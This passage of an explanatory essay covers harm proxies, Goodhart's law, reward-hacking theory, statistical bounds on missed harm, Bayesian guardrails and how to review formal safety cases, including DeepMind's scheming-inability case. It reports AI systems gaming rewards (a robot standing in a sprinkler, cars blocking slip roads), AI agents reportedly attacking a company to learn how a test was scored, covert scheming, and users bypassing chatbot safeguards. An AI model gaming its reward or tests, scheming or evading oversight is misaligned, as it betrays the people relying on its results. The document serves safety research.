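Passing the tests was weak evidence too. The verifier could prove equivalence to the trusted version for only 63.2 per cent of the specifications that gave the right verdict on every available case. An AI judge was even more lenient, scoring the accepted specifications 0.93 out of 1 on average for consistency with their programs, although the verifier could prove fewer than half of them equivalent to the trusted versions.

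### Testing the tests

Wang and colleagues also measured how good their test cases were. They changed one part of each specification they had proved correct and checked whether the cases exposed the change. The cases exposed 82 per cent of the 943 changes. Some changes went undetected because a test case broke two rules at once, so it still failed after the researchers had deleted one of them.

A tester can do the same with a harm proxy. For the poison list, the tester deletes bleach and runs the test again. If the measured rate of missed harm does not rise, the sample contains no case that depends on that entry, and the test would not have revealed the omission of sodium bromide either. The test needs some answers in which bleach is the only danger.

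The cases caught none of the 72 changes that made a specification too strict about a program's output, because the programs' correct outputs happened to meet the extra requirements. A proxy's tendency to raise false alarms can go unnoticed in the same way. If a chatbot never discusses disinfectants, a proxy that wrongly forbids the subject will raise no false alarms about it until a new version starts to answer questions about cleaning.

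The trusted specifications were not always right either. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 for review and found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed to match it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version. When a harm proxy disagrees with a label, the tester should likewise have new judges review the case before concluding that the proxy is wrong.

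### Where harm differs from software

A computer can generate thousands of test cases with little human effort by running a trusted program that gives the correct output for any input. No such program exists for harm, so a person has to label each case. A verifier can compare two specifications over all possible inputs at once, but people have to judge cases one at a time and may judge the same case differently a week later.

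When programmers disagree about what a program should do, they can usually ask the customer who ordered it. With a public chatbot, many people could reasonably expect to be asked, and the data on disagreement suggest that their answers would differ.

The judges also rarely see the harm itself. DICES asked raters whether a conversation could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm, and safety engineers would call such a conversation a hazard. Nobody tracked what happened to the users afterwards or established what would have happened without the chatbot. The labels are therefore a proxy too, and a classifier could match them perfectly while missing harms that nobody can foresee from the text. A tester can check for this by adding cases with a known outcome, such as answers that later appeared in medical case reports. One group of judges would see only the answer, and another would also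 learn how it affected the patient. If their verdicts differ, labels based on the text alone are a poor measure of harm in that field.

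## Bounding the harm that gets through when a system optimises against the proxy

A random test measures how often a proxy misses harm before anyone optimises a system against it. Optimisation changes which answers the system gives. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the answers a chatbot's poison list passes recommend a dangerous diet, and that users like these answers best because they promise quick results. The developer has the chatbot write several drafts that satisfy the list, then send the one with the highest predicted rating. If any draft is dangerous, the user receives a dangerous answer. With *n* independent drafts, the probability of this is

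1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

| Drafts per answer | Probability of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The list and the chance that a single draft is dangerous are the same in every row. The rate rises because the search concentrates on the cases the proxy gets wrong, where the ratings are highest. If users liked dangerous and safe answers equally, the rate would stay at 0.1 per cent, and if they liked dangerous answers less, it would fall.

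This mechanism is one reason for **Goodhart's law**, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the popular version as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Its example is an exam, whose marks reflect students' knowledge until the incentive to do well is strong enough that some cheat. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had attacked a real company in July, apparently mainly to find out how a test was scored.

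### Two bounds on missed harm

A developer who knows how far optimisation has changed a system's behaviour can bound the harm that the proxy misses. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in the reference distribution and *Q*(*x*) its probability after optimisation. Let *M* be the set of harmful cases that the proxy passes. The developer uses a random sample to estimate the rate of missed harm in the reference distribution, *p* = *P*(*M*). The rate after optimisation is *Q*(*M*).

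Suppose first that no case becomes more than *C* times likelier than it was in testing, so that *Q*(*x*) ≤ *C* × *P*(*x*) for every *x*. Adding this up over the cases in *M* gives

*Q*(*M*) ≤ *C* × *p*

With *p* at 0.1 per cent and *C* at 100, missed harm can reach at most 10 per cent. Choosing the best of 100 drafts makes no answer more than 100 times more likely, so this bound applies to the example above, where the true figure was 9.5 per cent. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, builds in this kind of limit. It picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of the reference distribution instead of taking the best option, so no option can become more than 100 times more likely.

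A single unusual case can make *C* very large. The **chi-squared divergence** averages the change over all cases instead:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) × (*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) − 1)²

It is zero if optimisation has changed nothing. To get a bound from it, write *I*(*x*) for a function that is 1 if *x* is in *M* and 0 otherwise. The increase in missed harm is

*Q*(*M*) − *p* = Σ *P*(*x*) × (*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) − 1) × (*I*(*x*) − *p*)

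Subtracting *p* in the last bracket makes no difference, because the changes in probability add up to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares. These are √*D* for the first bracket and √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for the second, so

*Q*(*M*) ≤ *p* + √(*D* × *p*(1 − *p*))

| Chi-squared divergence *D* | Bound on missed harm when *p* = 0.1% |
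|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10.1% |
| 100 | 31.7% |

Even a divergence *D* of 0.1 allows an elevenfold increase in the probability of missed harm. No one can tighten these bounds without further information. When *D* is 10, a system would reach the bound by making every missed harm about 101 times more likely and everything else slightly less likely.

Which bound is lower depends on how the behaviour has changed. Suppose an answer that made up 0.01 per cent of the test becomes 200 times likelier, and all the others become slightly rarer. The first bound is then 20 per cent, but *D* is only about 4, so the second is 6.4 per cent. If the system instead picks the best of 100 drafts, the first bound is lower, at 10 per cent, because *D* can be as high as 49, which puts the second at 22 per cent.

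Both bounds increase the number of answers that must be sampled in testing. If *C* is 100, keeping missed harm below 1 per cent requires a tested rate below 0.01 per cent. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 sampled answers with no missed harm among them. If *D* is 10, the tested rate must be about 0.001 per cent, which takes 300,000 such answers.

### Cases that testing never reached

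If a system produces something that had no chance of appearing in the test, *C* and *D* are infinite and neither bound gives any protection. A language model assigns some probability to almost any text, so in practice *C* and *D* may be finite but too large for the bounds to be useful.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one case. Suppose optimisation makes no single answer more than 1.1 times as likely as before, given the conversation so far. Over 50 answers these factors can multiply, making a whole conversation up to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. If the harm builds up over a conversation, the developer has to sample whole conversations for the test and apply the bounds to them.

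Users can also search for the proxy's mistakes. A case includes both the question and the answer, so people who share prompts that get round a poison list make dangerous cases more likely. Limiting how far the chatbot departs from its tested behaviour does not prevent this change in the questions.

### A reward that leaves something out

The two bounds hold for any search, but they do not predict whether a search will do damage. Most research on that question comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that is a proxy for what its designers want. A system that pursues some other goal while obeying a safety rule is slightly different, but a chatbot that maximises ratings while obeying a poison list is in effect maximising a reward that omits every harm the list misses.

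Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a reward omits something people value. In their example, the four valuable attributes of a website that recommends content are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

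Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and well-being both start at 7. The system raises revenue and engagement equally, taking the resources equally from diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
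| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first, because the neglected attributes were worth improving, and then falls below its starting level. A designer who checked only halfway through would conclude that the proxy was working well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its minimum. Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level. It assumes that people always prefer more of each attribute and that more of any attribute uses up resources. Two further conditions matter most. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, nothing can fall below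 zero, so the loss is limited. Omitting users' health from a reward is more dangerous than omitting their convenience, because health can fall further.

One remedy is to keep constant the attributes that the proxy omits, as impact measures try to do. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility, but the system has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. People can also keep replacing the reward with one that covers whatever they currently care about most. This does not help in the worst case, where the system may waste resources, because the only result people can guarantee is the one they get by switching it off immediately. It works if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not stop them from changing its reward.

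### When nobody can exploit a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy reward is safe to optimise, whatever the method. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

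In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives a point for the attic only is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. It omits the kitchen, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

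Even this proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with a probability of 60 per cent, earns 0.6 points from both the proxy and the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen, with certainty, earns nothing from the proxy and 1 point from the owner. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner prefers the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose from all policies, including random ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The reward sets the weights, so it defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in behaviour increases one and decreases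 the other. Restricting the system to policies that are nearly the best according to the proxy does not remove the problem, because such a change is still possible among those policies.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not show that the damaging change is likely to occur, and neither does Richens and colleagues' theorem on objectives that depend only on outcomes. Skalse and colleagues' definition also counts behaviour that is good in reality but scores badly on the proxy, although a system optimising the proxy is unlikely to discover such behaviour. They accept that their definition may be too strict.

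They also found an exception for systems with only finitely many policies to choose from, where there is always a proxy that differs from the true reward and still cannot be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result, which fails when the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line.

The 2026 paper is mainly about world models. It calls two models of the same environment *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If policies may change over time, every two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them predicts the same value for every policy. The exception for finite sets of policies does not carry over from rewards to world models, because value depends on a world model in a more complicated way than on a reward. However, the paper derives a "safe horizon" within which a system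 can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

A search can exploit mistakes in the model as well as in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation for model errors uses an error rate per step, ε, which has to hold for the optimised system. If optimisation makes the model's errors 100 times more likely, an ε of one in ten thousand becomes one in a hundred. Over 100 steps, this reduces the lower bound on the probability of meeting the specification from 99 to 37 per cent.

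### Stopping before the true result gets worse

Since the true result often improves before it falls, a developer could try to stop optimising in time. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this rise and fall occurs in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies that were closer to it or further away. As they optimised the proxies harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not estimate how often the effect occurs in real systems, but it shows that the effect can occur without a specially designed proxy.

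The explanation is geometric. The possible frequencies of actions form a solid with flat faces, and each policy is a point in it. Suppose the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is at most *θ*, where *θ* is less than 90 degrees. Optimisation first moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also improves the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and slide along it, and later faces turn it further.

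If the path has turned by an angle *φ* from the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward's direction could be as large as *φ* + *θ*. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward may be falling. The developer doesn't need to know the true reward to detect this point, because the proxy improves more slowly as the path turns. The rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin *θ* × its largest possible value

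If *θ* is 30 degrees, optimisation stops once the path has turned by more than 60 degrees and the proxy is therefore improving at less than half its original speed.

In the experiments, this rule prevented a fall every time. It also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as *any* reward within the angle might get worse. If the developer sets *θ* too small, the rule may provide no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by having experts judge the true reward directly. But if the experts judge only the kinds of case that came up in testing, their estimate may be too small, because the proxy's worst errors may lie elsewhere.

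### Staying close to tested behaviour

A developer can also penalise a system for moving away from the behaviour the proxy was designed for. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

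One traffic simulation used average speed as a proxy for short journey times. Among human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. A system that controlled some of the cars and maximised average speed used them to block the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, while the cars waiting to join hardly moved.

Their main theorem measures rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. If the correlation is *r* and *D* is the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies produce, then

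true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)) / *r*

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 0.8 standard deviations. If *D* is 1, the true reward has improved by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If *D* is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.5 standard deviations, so the formula no longer rules out a loss. If a developer maximises the right-hand side and the result is above zero, the system is guaranteed to do better than the base policy. Like the bounds on missed harm, the theorem gives no protection if the system reaches situations that the base policy never does.

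Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. In the diabetes setting, it gave the cost of insulin more weight than patients' health. In the language model setting, the proxy was a small network trained to predict human preferences, and a larger network's output served as the true reward. In a grid world, a robot that was meant to water tomatoes could instead stand in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. The table gives the true reward. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

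| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

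In every setting, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, while optimising with the chi-squared penalty did better than the base policy. However, each penalty result uses whichever of several penalty strengths worked best. Identifying the best strength requires the true reward, which a developer would not normally have.

The usual penalty compares the policies' choices in each situation, not the situations that follow from those choices. This explains the result for diabetes. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little from the base policy in any single decision, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

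The usual penalty also measures change by the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) over the optimised system's cases. Because a logarithm grows slowly, making a rare case much more likely adds little to the penalty. If the rate of missed harm in testing was 0.1 per cent, a KL divergence of 0.37 allows it to rise to 10 per cent, and a divergence of 6.9 allows it to reach 100 per cent.

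*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy with feedback and proves, under its assumptions, that the result is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. The best policy for the repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy. But both guarantees concern average reward. A hospital system could improve patients' average health and still kill more of them than before, so a specification against harm needs a separate limit on *Q*(*M*).

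### Safety under every candidate definition

When the true standard of harm is fixed but unknown, an author who cannot decide between several definitions can require the system to be safe under all of them. If one of them matches the intent, the system does no harm that the requirement misses, even if the author doesn't know which one it is.

The cost is that the definitions can rule out useful behaviour between them. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether his illness is terminal, and it is. The author is considering three definitions of a harmful answer:

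- **A.** It leaves him worse off than no answer would.
- **B.** It causes him distress.
- **C.** It leaves him worse off than the best available answer would.

Suppose that the truth would upset him but let him plan his last months, and that this would be best for him overall.

| Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| A refusal to answer | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
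| False reassurance | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |

If the author requires safety under definitions A and B, the chatbot has to refuse. Adding C forbids refusal too, so the chatbot has no permitted option. As with conflicting hand-written rules, the author then has to drop one of the definitions or weaken it, for example by allowing mild distress.

Karwowski and colleagues describe a less rigid method for rewards. It considers every reward within the angle *θ* of the proxy and chooses the policy whose lowest score across these rewards is highest. This always selects a policy, even if every policy does badly under at least one of the rewards.

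Several definitions together miss less harm in testing than one does, just as several hand-written rules do. If all of them miss a harm in only 0.001 per cent of tested answers, a system with *C* at 100 causes harm that they all miss in at most 0.1 per cent of its answers. But a search will concentrate on the harms that all the definitions miss, and the requirement does not protect people if none of the candidate definitions is right.

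### Bounding harm over many theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give more weight to theories that fit the evidence, whereas requiring safety under every candidate treats a far-fetched definition like a plausible one. Their theories predict what the system will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. Theories can differ about the world or about what "harm" means. Each starts with a *prior* probability, which the evidence updates to a *posterior* probability.

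They imagine a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the correct member may be outvoted. Using the highest estimate is always safe, but then a single implausible theory can block everything. They therefore use the highest estimate among the theories that are plausible enough.

To find these, they rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory stays in the set if it has at least a share *α* of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Here is an invented example with four theories about one action:

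| Theory | Posterior | Share of the running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | 60% |

The posterior-weighted average estimate is about 1.2 per cent. With *α* at 5 per cent, the first three theories stay in the set and the cautious estimate is 4 per cent. With *α* at 0.5 per cent, the fourth stays too, and the cautious estimate rises to 60 per cent.

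Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set for ever with probability at least 1 − *δ*. As long as it does, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. If the four theories began with equal priors of 25 per cent, an *α* of 5 per cent gives just under 80 per cent confidence that the true theory stays in the set, and an *α* of 0.5 per cent gives just under 98 per cent. With a thousand equally likely theories, 95 per cent confidence requires an *α* below 0.005 per cent, so the set may include some very unlikely theories.

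This guarantee covers every action at every moment, whereas a tested error rate is an average over a reference distribution. A system cannot defeat it by searching for unusual actions, because the cautious estimate is valid for those too. The data also need not come from one fixed distribution. But the true theory must be among the candidates and have a prior above zero. If every candidate contains the same mistaken idea of harm, the mistake will not show up in the calculation.

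Evidence cannot always narrow down the theories either. Suppose one theory predicts when harm *occurs* and another when the system *records* harm, and that they agree about everything else. As long as the recording works, both predict the same data, so their relative probability doesn't change. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough *α*, both theories will very probably stay in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system can then avoid tampering without having seen an example of it.

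A test of the method used a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The machine exploded, killing the player, if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. A guardrail used 1,024 theories about the levers to estimate the risk of each pull, and blocked any pull whose estimated risk was above a limit. With *α* near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the player rarely died but won little. With *α* near 1, it blocked little and the player often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates.

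A second guardrail, which used the true theory, still let many players die when the limit on the risk of death per pull was 10 per cent. A player who takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of dying, so a specification that limits the risk of each action also has to limit the total risk.

Nobody can calculate exact posteriors for theories as detailed as a real system would need, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks. They list this estimation as an open problem because an agent that proposes actions might learn to find loopholes in the estimator. The estimator would then be another proxy, and an error rate measured before the agent began its search could again rise by a factor of up to *C*.

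## Judging a safety guarantee that rests on a proxy

Suppose a company offers a hospital an AI system that controls painkiller pumps. The company supplies a formal proof and describes the system as "mathematically proven never to harm a patient". The hospital's reviewer checks the proof and finds no mistake, but still has to decide whether the proof supports the company's claim. Reviewers of other safety proofs face the same difficulty.

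In safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the proof would normally be one part of a **safety case**. Feakins and colleagues describe this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The reviewer can test the argument with six questions.

### What does the proof cover?

The company's formula states that, in the world model, no patient ever receives more than 10 mg of the drug in an hour. The word "harm" does not appear in it. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels that a claim like the company's runs together:

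- **Property:** what should always or never be true. Here, no patient suffers an overdose.
- **Specification:** a formal description of what the system does. Here, it is the 10 mg rule.
- **Implementation:** the program that runs on the pump.
- **Reality:** a drug entering a particular person's body.

The company's proof covers only the connection between the program and the rule, so the other connections need separate evidence. Even the proved connection can be weaker than it looks. Hatfield-Dodds points out that computers round numbers, so a proof that treats a neural network's numbers as exact may not apply to the network that actually runs.

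The reviewer also has to confirm that the proof describes the pump on the ward. Ammann lists this among the open problems for formal guarantees, because people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to this system. After a software update, the proof may no longer describe the pump.

Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove several cryptographic guarantees of the Signal messaging protocol, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. The project is a useful example of how to state a proof's scope, because it covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app. When the researchers tried the method on older versions with known flaws, it correctly failed to verify them. The hospital's reviewer can ask for a similar test, in which the pump's maker deliberately breaks its program. If the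 proof still succeeds, the specification has a gap.

### Which world model does it assume?

The company's model assumes that the pump delivers exactly what the program orders. Valves leak and sensors fail, so the company estimates that in any hour the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. If ε is this hourly chance of error and *n* is the number of hours, Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability that the rule holds in reality is

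one patient for 50 hours: 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95  
20 patients for 50 hours each: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Together, the proof and the error estimate therefore support only about 37 per cent confidence that all 20 patients stay within the limit. The chance of an overdose may be lower than 63 per cent, because many model errors do not cause one. For example, if a valve sticks shut, the model is wrong but the patient receives no drug.

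The company would have to reduce ε to about one in 100,000 to support 99 per cent confidence over 1,000 steps. By the rule of three, showing this from a random sample would take about 300,000 hours of pump operation with no model errors.

The formula also requires the chance of an error at each step to be at most 0.1 per cent *given that the model has been right so far*. A company might instead have measured how often errors occur at each step across all runs. In that case, one run in a thousand could go wrong in the first hour, a different one in the second, and so on, until every run of 1,000 hours contained an error. The bound would then be 1 − 1,000 × 0.001, which is zero.

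### What does the proxy leave out?

Even 37 per cent is too generous as a measure of confidence that nobody suffers an overdose, because it concerns only the 10 mg rule. A frail patient may stop breathing after 8 mg. Every patient who suffers an overdose has either received more than 10 mg in some hour or has not, so the reviewer has to add the two probabilities. If *q* is the probability that a patient stays within the limit and suffers an overdose anyway, then for one patient

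probability of an overdose ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ + *q*

Suppose *q* is at most 1 per cent. The table shows how the two kinds of error add up.

| | From model error | From missed harm | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, 50 hours | 4.9% | 1% | 5.9% |
| 20 patients, 50 hours each | 63.2% | 20% | 83.2% |
| 20 patients, perfect world model | 0% | 20% | 20% |

In the second row, confidence that all 20 patients avoid an overdose falls from 37 to about 17 per cent. The last row shows why the reviewer can't put off dealing with specification error until the model is good enough. Better valves and sensors reduce only the values in the first column. The proof doesn't provide a value for *q*, which has to come from people judging what happened to patients.

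The sum also covers only overdoses. A patient whose pump delivers too little may spend a night in severe pain, and another may become addicted. Whether these outcomes count as harm depends on what the company meant by the word.

### Who chose the default and the thresholds?

The 10 mg limit was a choice, and so was comparing each patient with one who receives no painkiller. Because of that comparison, untreated pain does not count as harm. The reviewer should ask who made these choices, when, and whether patients or doctors had a say. A company that sets the limit after seeing its own results can choose one that its product meets.

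Google DeepMind left a threshold of this kind open in its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model. The case concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a system can cause severe harm this way only if it understands its own situation and can hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans. DeepMind then uses tests on proxy tasks to argue that the model does not have both abilities.

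*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found when they examined this argument over three months. The safety case does not define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind has described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and has said that society, not the company, should decide whether a given harm is severe.

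DeepMind's reason is somewhat persuasive, and Dalrymple and colleagues also want society to set the criteria for acceptable risk. But the reviewers reply that until society agrees on those criteria, the developer has to state what scale of harm its argument covers, because nobody can review a claim about an undefined property. The reviewers set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

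To challenge the claim that severe harm requires great stealth, the reviewers cite two accidents in which nobody hid anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. By the reviewers' own threshold, only the CrowdStrike failure was severe, so only it counts against the claim. An incident that killed 60 people would also fall below that threshold, although it would exceed the one in California's and New York's laws on frontier AI.

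A developer can leave the final decision to society and still publish a provisional number, along with who chose it and why. Others can then recalculate the result with a different number.

### What did the tests cover?

The pump company has records of 300 adults with healthy kidneys who used ordinary pumps under a nurse's control and never received more than 10 mg in an hour. Doctors read the records and found no overdoses. By the rule of three, this gives the 1 per cent upper bound on *q*, with 95 per cent confidence.

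However, the nurses usually gave much less than 10 mg. An AI system that tries to minimise reported pain may give 9.9 mg hour after hour. If no course of treatment is more than five times as likely under the system as under the nurses, the bound on missed harm rises to 5 per cent. If the system produces courses of treatment that never occur in the records, there is no bound. The company has not yet compared the two patterns of dosing, so the 1 per cent figure applies only to the nurses' decisions.

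Longer testing may not solve this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. People can also change their behaviour in response to a system. A self-driving car may pass a million miles of tests and then face drivers who become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

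### What happens outside the tested range?

The company's records include no children and no one with kidney disease. The reviewer needs to know whether the system can detect such patients and how it handles them.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system in use for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup that can take over. Switching the system off is not always safe. A self-driving car on a motorway still needs a controller. A pump that shuts down leaves the patient in pain, so the pump's backup might give a low fixed dose and call a nurse. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

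A monitor that compares observations with the world model will catch a leaking valve, but not the frail patient who stops breathing after 8 mg, because the dose matches the model's prediction. To detect harm that the proxy misses, the hospital has to monitor something closer to the harm itself, such as the patient's breathing.

None of this is possible unless the developer first states the range. DeepMind's safety case covers "internal deployment", but its reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether "the AI model" included the tools and long-term memory that engineers might attach to it. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and did not know whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment, so DeepMind may have answers it did not publish.

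The reviewers also ask how long such a case remains valid. The safety argument relies on the AI system being unable to understand its own situation, but developers are working to improve this ability because it makes systems more useful. The case should therefore list the observed behaviours that would make it invalid.

### Are such guarantees worth pursuing?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can model the world well enough to guarantee safety against the threats that matter most. Proving whether a new virus is harmful would require modelling its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, specially simplified cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's initial state in enough detail to start the simulation. For misinformation, the modeller would have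 to predict who reads a chatbot's answer and what they do with it.

The critics accept that formal verification works on software. Engineers used it to check the programs that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but those proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for around a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent. Hatfield-Dodds concludes from this gap between model and reality that researchers should instead spend the time on *threat modelling*, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem.

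Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This is a good reply to the claim that accurate models are impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that people could read or audit such a model. It also doesn't cover accidents such as the CrowdStrike update, which caused enormous damage without any plan.

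Their stronger reply is that many useful properties need little modelling. They propose proving that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, that AI hardware works only in a permitted place or for a limited time, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make listed pathogens. Omohundro has also suggested that a synthesiser should make only sequences that a competent authority has digitally signed. The proof would then show that the machine makes nothing unsigned, and the authority can refuse to sign a sequence when nobody knows whether it is safe.

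Requiring the machine to make only sequences that a committee has signed makes the proof feasible, because the committee judges what is harmful. If the committee signs a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it without violating the specification. The proof is still valuable because it stops people from bypassing the committee, but the machine's maker cannot describe it as proven harmless.

The two sides are partly discussing different proposals, both of which appear in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. Besides the synthesiser with a list, the paper describes a "bioengineering agent" that would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. The agent's world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease, so the critics' objection fully applies to it. The objection hardly affects the login system. Hatfield-Dodds, too, wants formal verification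 to remain part of a wider portfolio of safety research.

### What the British programme now verifies

Safeguarded AI, the programme that Ammann directs at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved towards narrower properties. Its 2024 plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely. AI has also advanced faster than expected, and £18 million once meant for training specialised AI systems has gone to verification tools instead.

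In an interview about the change, ARIA (2025) reported that the tools would no longer focus narrowly on systems that control physical processes, but would also serve areas such as software and hardware verification. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Ammann's £59 million programme is funding eight projects. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme has dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although power grids and clinical trials remain among its possible later uses.

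Software is a sensible place to start with formal verification, because engineers can write down exactly how it should behave. There is also evidence that verification works. In an American military programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA (2026) describes formal methods as proving that "a system's behaviour is confined to its specification". A reviewer can accept that description without accepting that the specification excludes all harm.

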